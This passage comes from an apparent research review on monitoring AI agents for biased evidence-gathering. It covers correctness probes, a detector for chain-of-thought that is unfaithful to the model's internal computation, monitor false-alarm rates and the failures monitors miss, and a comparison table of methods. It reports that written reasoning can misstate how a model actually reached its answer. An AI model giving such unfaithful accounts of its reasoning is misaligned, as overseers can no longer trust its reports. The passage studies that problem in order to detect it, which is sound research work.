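Luo, Dahan and Zhu found that combining the readings from before and after the question predicted success better than either alone. But an earlier version that used only the first reading also had much less training data (39 examples compared with 556 for the largest model), so comparing the two versions can't show how much the second reading helped.

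They then tried using the signal to decide when to intervene. The student wrote several possible questions, and the system intervened if the predicted chance of success after any of them was 60% or lower. It asked the teacher the most promising question, and the student rewrote its step using the reply. In the version that also used a separate model to find weak steps, the system intervened in 539 cases, of which the student had previously gotten 277 wrong and 262 right.

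According to the published figures, accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points in the cases the student had been getting wrong and fell by 7.4 points in the others, for an overall gain of 0.2 points. Some of the help and harm would probably have occurred if the student had tried again without help, because its score on a problem it solved five times out of five can only stay the same or fall.

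The probe predicts whether the answer will be correct, not which hypothesis the model holds. For the headache patient, a low score might be a sign that the interview was going badly, but it wouldn't show that the examiner favoured tension headache or should ask about the jaw. The questions also differed from those in an interview because the teacher was a copy of the student and had no new facts to offer. One student asked whether its reasoning would still hold if a hall contained 1,001 students instead of 1,000. No one has tested the probe on conversations where the answers provide new evidence.

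### Comparing written reasoning with internal computation

A model's written reasoning may describe an open-minded search that doesn't match its internal computation. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector for such mismatches. In each sentence, it selects words where the model was uncertain and where a different word would change what follows. It uses attribution graphs to trace the computation behind those words. It then maps how the sentences relate, once from the traced computation and once from the model's representation of the written text. A large distance between the two maps suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful, or doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

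With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector was right on 69% to 78% of examples, depending on the set of questions. A language model that judged the text alone was right on 53% to 74%. Both were scored against human annotators' judgements of which reasoning looked unfaithful, because nobody has a full record of what the model computed. The detector did much worse in most tests where it was trained on mathematics and tested on another subject, or the reverse.

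In an interview, a warning from this detector would be a reason to distrust the model's account of why it asked a question. The warning wouldn't show which diagnosis led to the question, and the question could still be a good one.

### False alarms and misses

A narrow line of questions is often justified. An examiner who hears that one side of a patient's face has suddenly drooped should ask about stroke and little else, because delay is dangerous. An examiner late in an interview may ask about only one disease because earlier answers have ruled out the others. A monitor that counts topics will flag both examiners as biased. It would work better if it evaluated each question by what the examiner knew at the time and how harmful it would be to miss each disease.

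False alarms matter more when bias is uncommon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 interviews are biased and a detector correctly classifies 78% of both the biased and the unbiased ones. It will flag 78 biased interviews and 198 unbiased ones, so nearly three-quarters of its warnings will be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable if a warning only prompts one extra question, but not if it ends the interview.

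Monitors that look only at questions will also miss agents that ask about both sides and then disregard one of the answers. In Xiao and Yu's test of result order, when the misleading document was listed first, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the document supporting the right candidate in 193 of 200 trials but still named the wrong candidate in 69% of those 193. Labeling each stage of a search, as Xiao and Yu do, reveals this failure, but counting the documents opened would not.

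The web searches had a similar gap. In 30.7% of runs with the best of the four programs, the agent retrieved the right answer but didn't give it. The judge flagged fixation on a wrong answer in only 9.7% of that program's runs. In an example from Yen and colleagues, the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses when the answer was a Kenyan actor, and it didn't use a page about him that was in its results. Some of these agents may have overlooked one name among many, so an ignored answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

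### Which methods have worked on live agents

| Method | What the observer needs | Usable in deployment? | Tried on agents gathering evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule applied to questions | The chance of each question under each hypothesis | Yes, with estimated chances | No |
| Symptom coverage | A table of diseases and their symptoms | Yes | No |
| Judge of search queries | The right answer | No | Yes, on web searches |
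| Comparison with random or best choice | What each available test would show | Only with estimates | Yes, in simulated gene networks |
| Paired reruns | A task that can start again | For documents and code, but not patients | Yes, in fictional document collections |
| Probe for the favoured answer | Internal activity and training examples | Only with access to the model | No, on multiple-choice questions |
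| Probe on question-asking | Internal activity and training examples | Only with access to the model | No, on maths problems with no new evidence |
| Written reasoning against computation | Internal activity and labelled reasoning | Only with access to the model | No |

Paired reruns have the strongest support because they change the guess and measure what the agent does next. But Xiao and Yu used them to study agents under controlled conditions, not to detect biased runs among ordinary ones.

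Researchers could validate such a detector by planting different guesses in randomly chosen runs and testing whether it recovers them from the questions or the internal activity alone. The test should include agents that follow a checklist without any guess, and cases where a narrow focus is correct. None of these studies included such a test.
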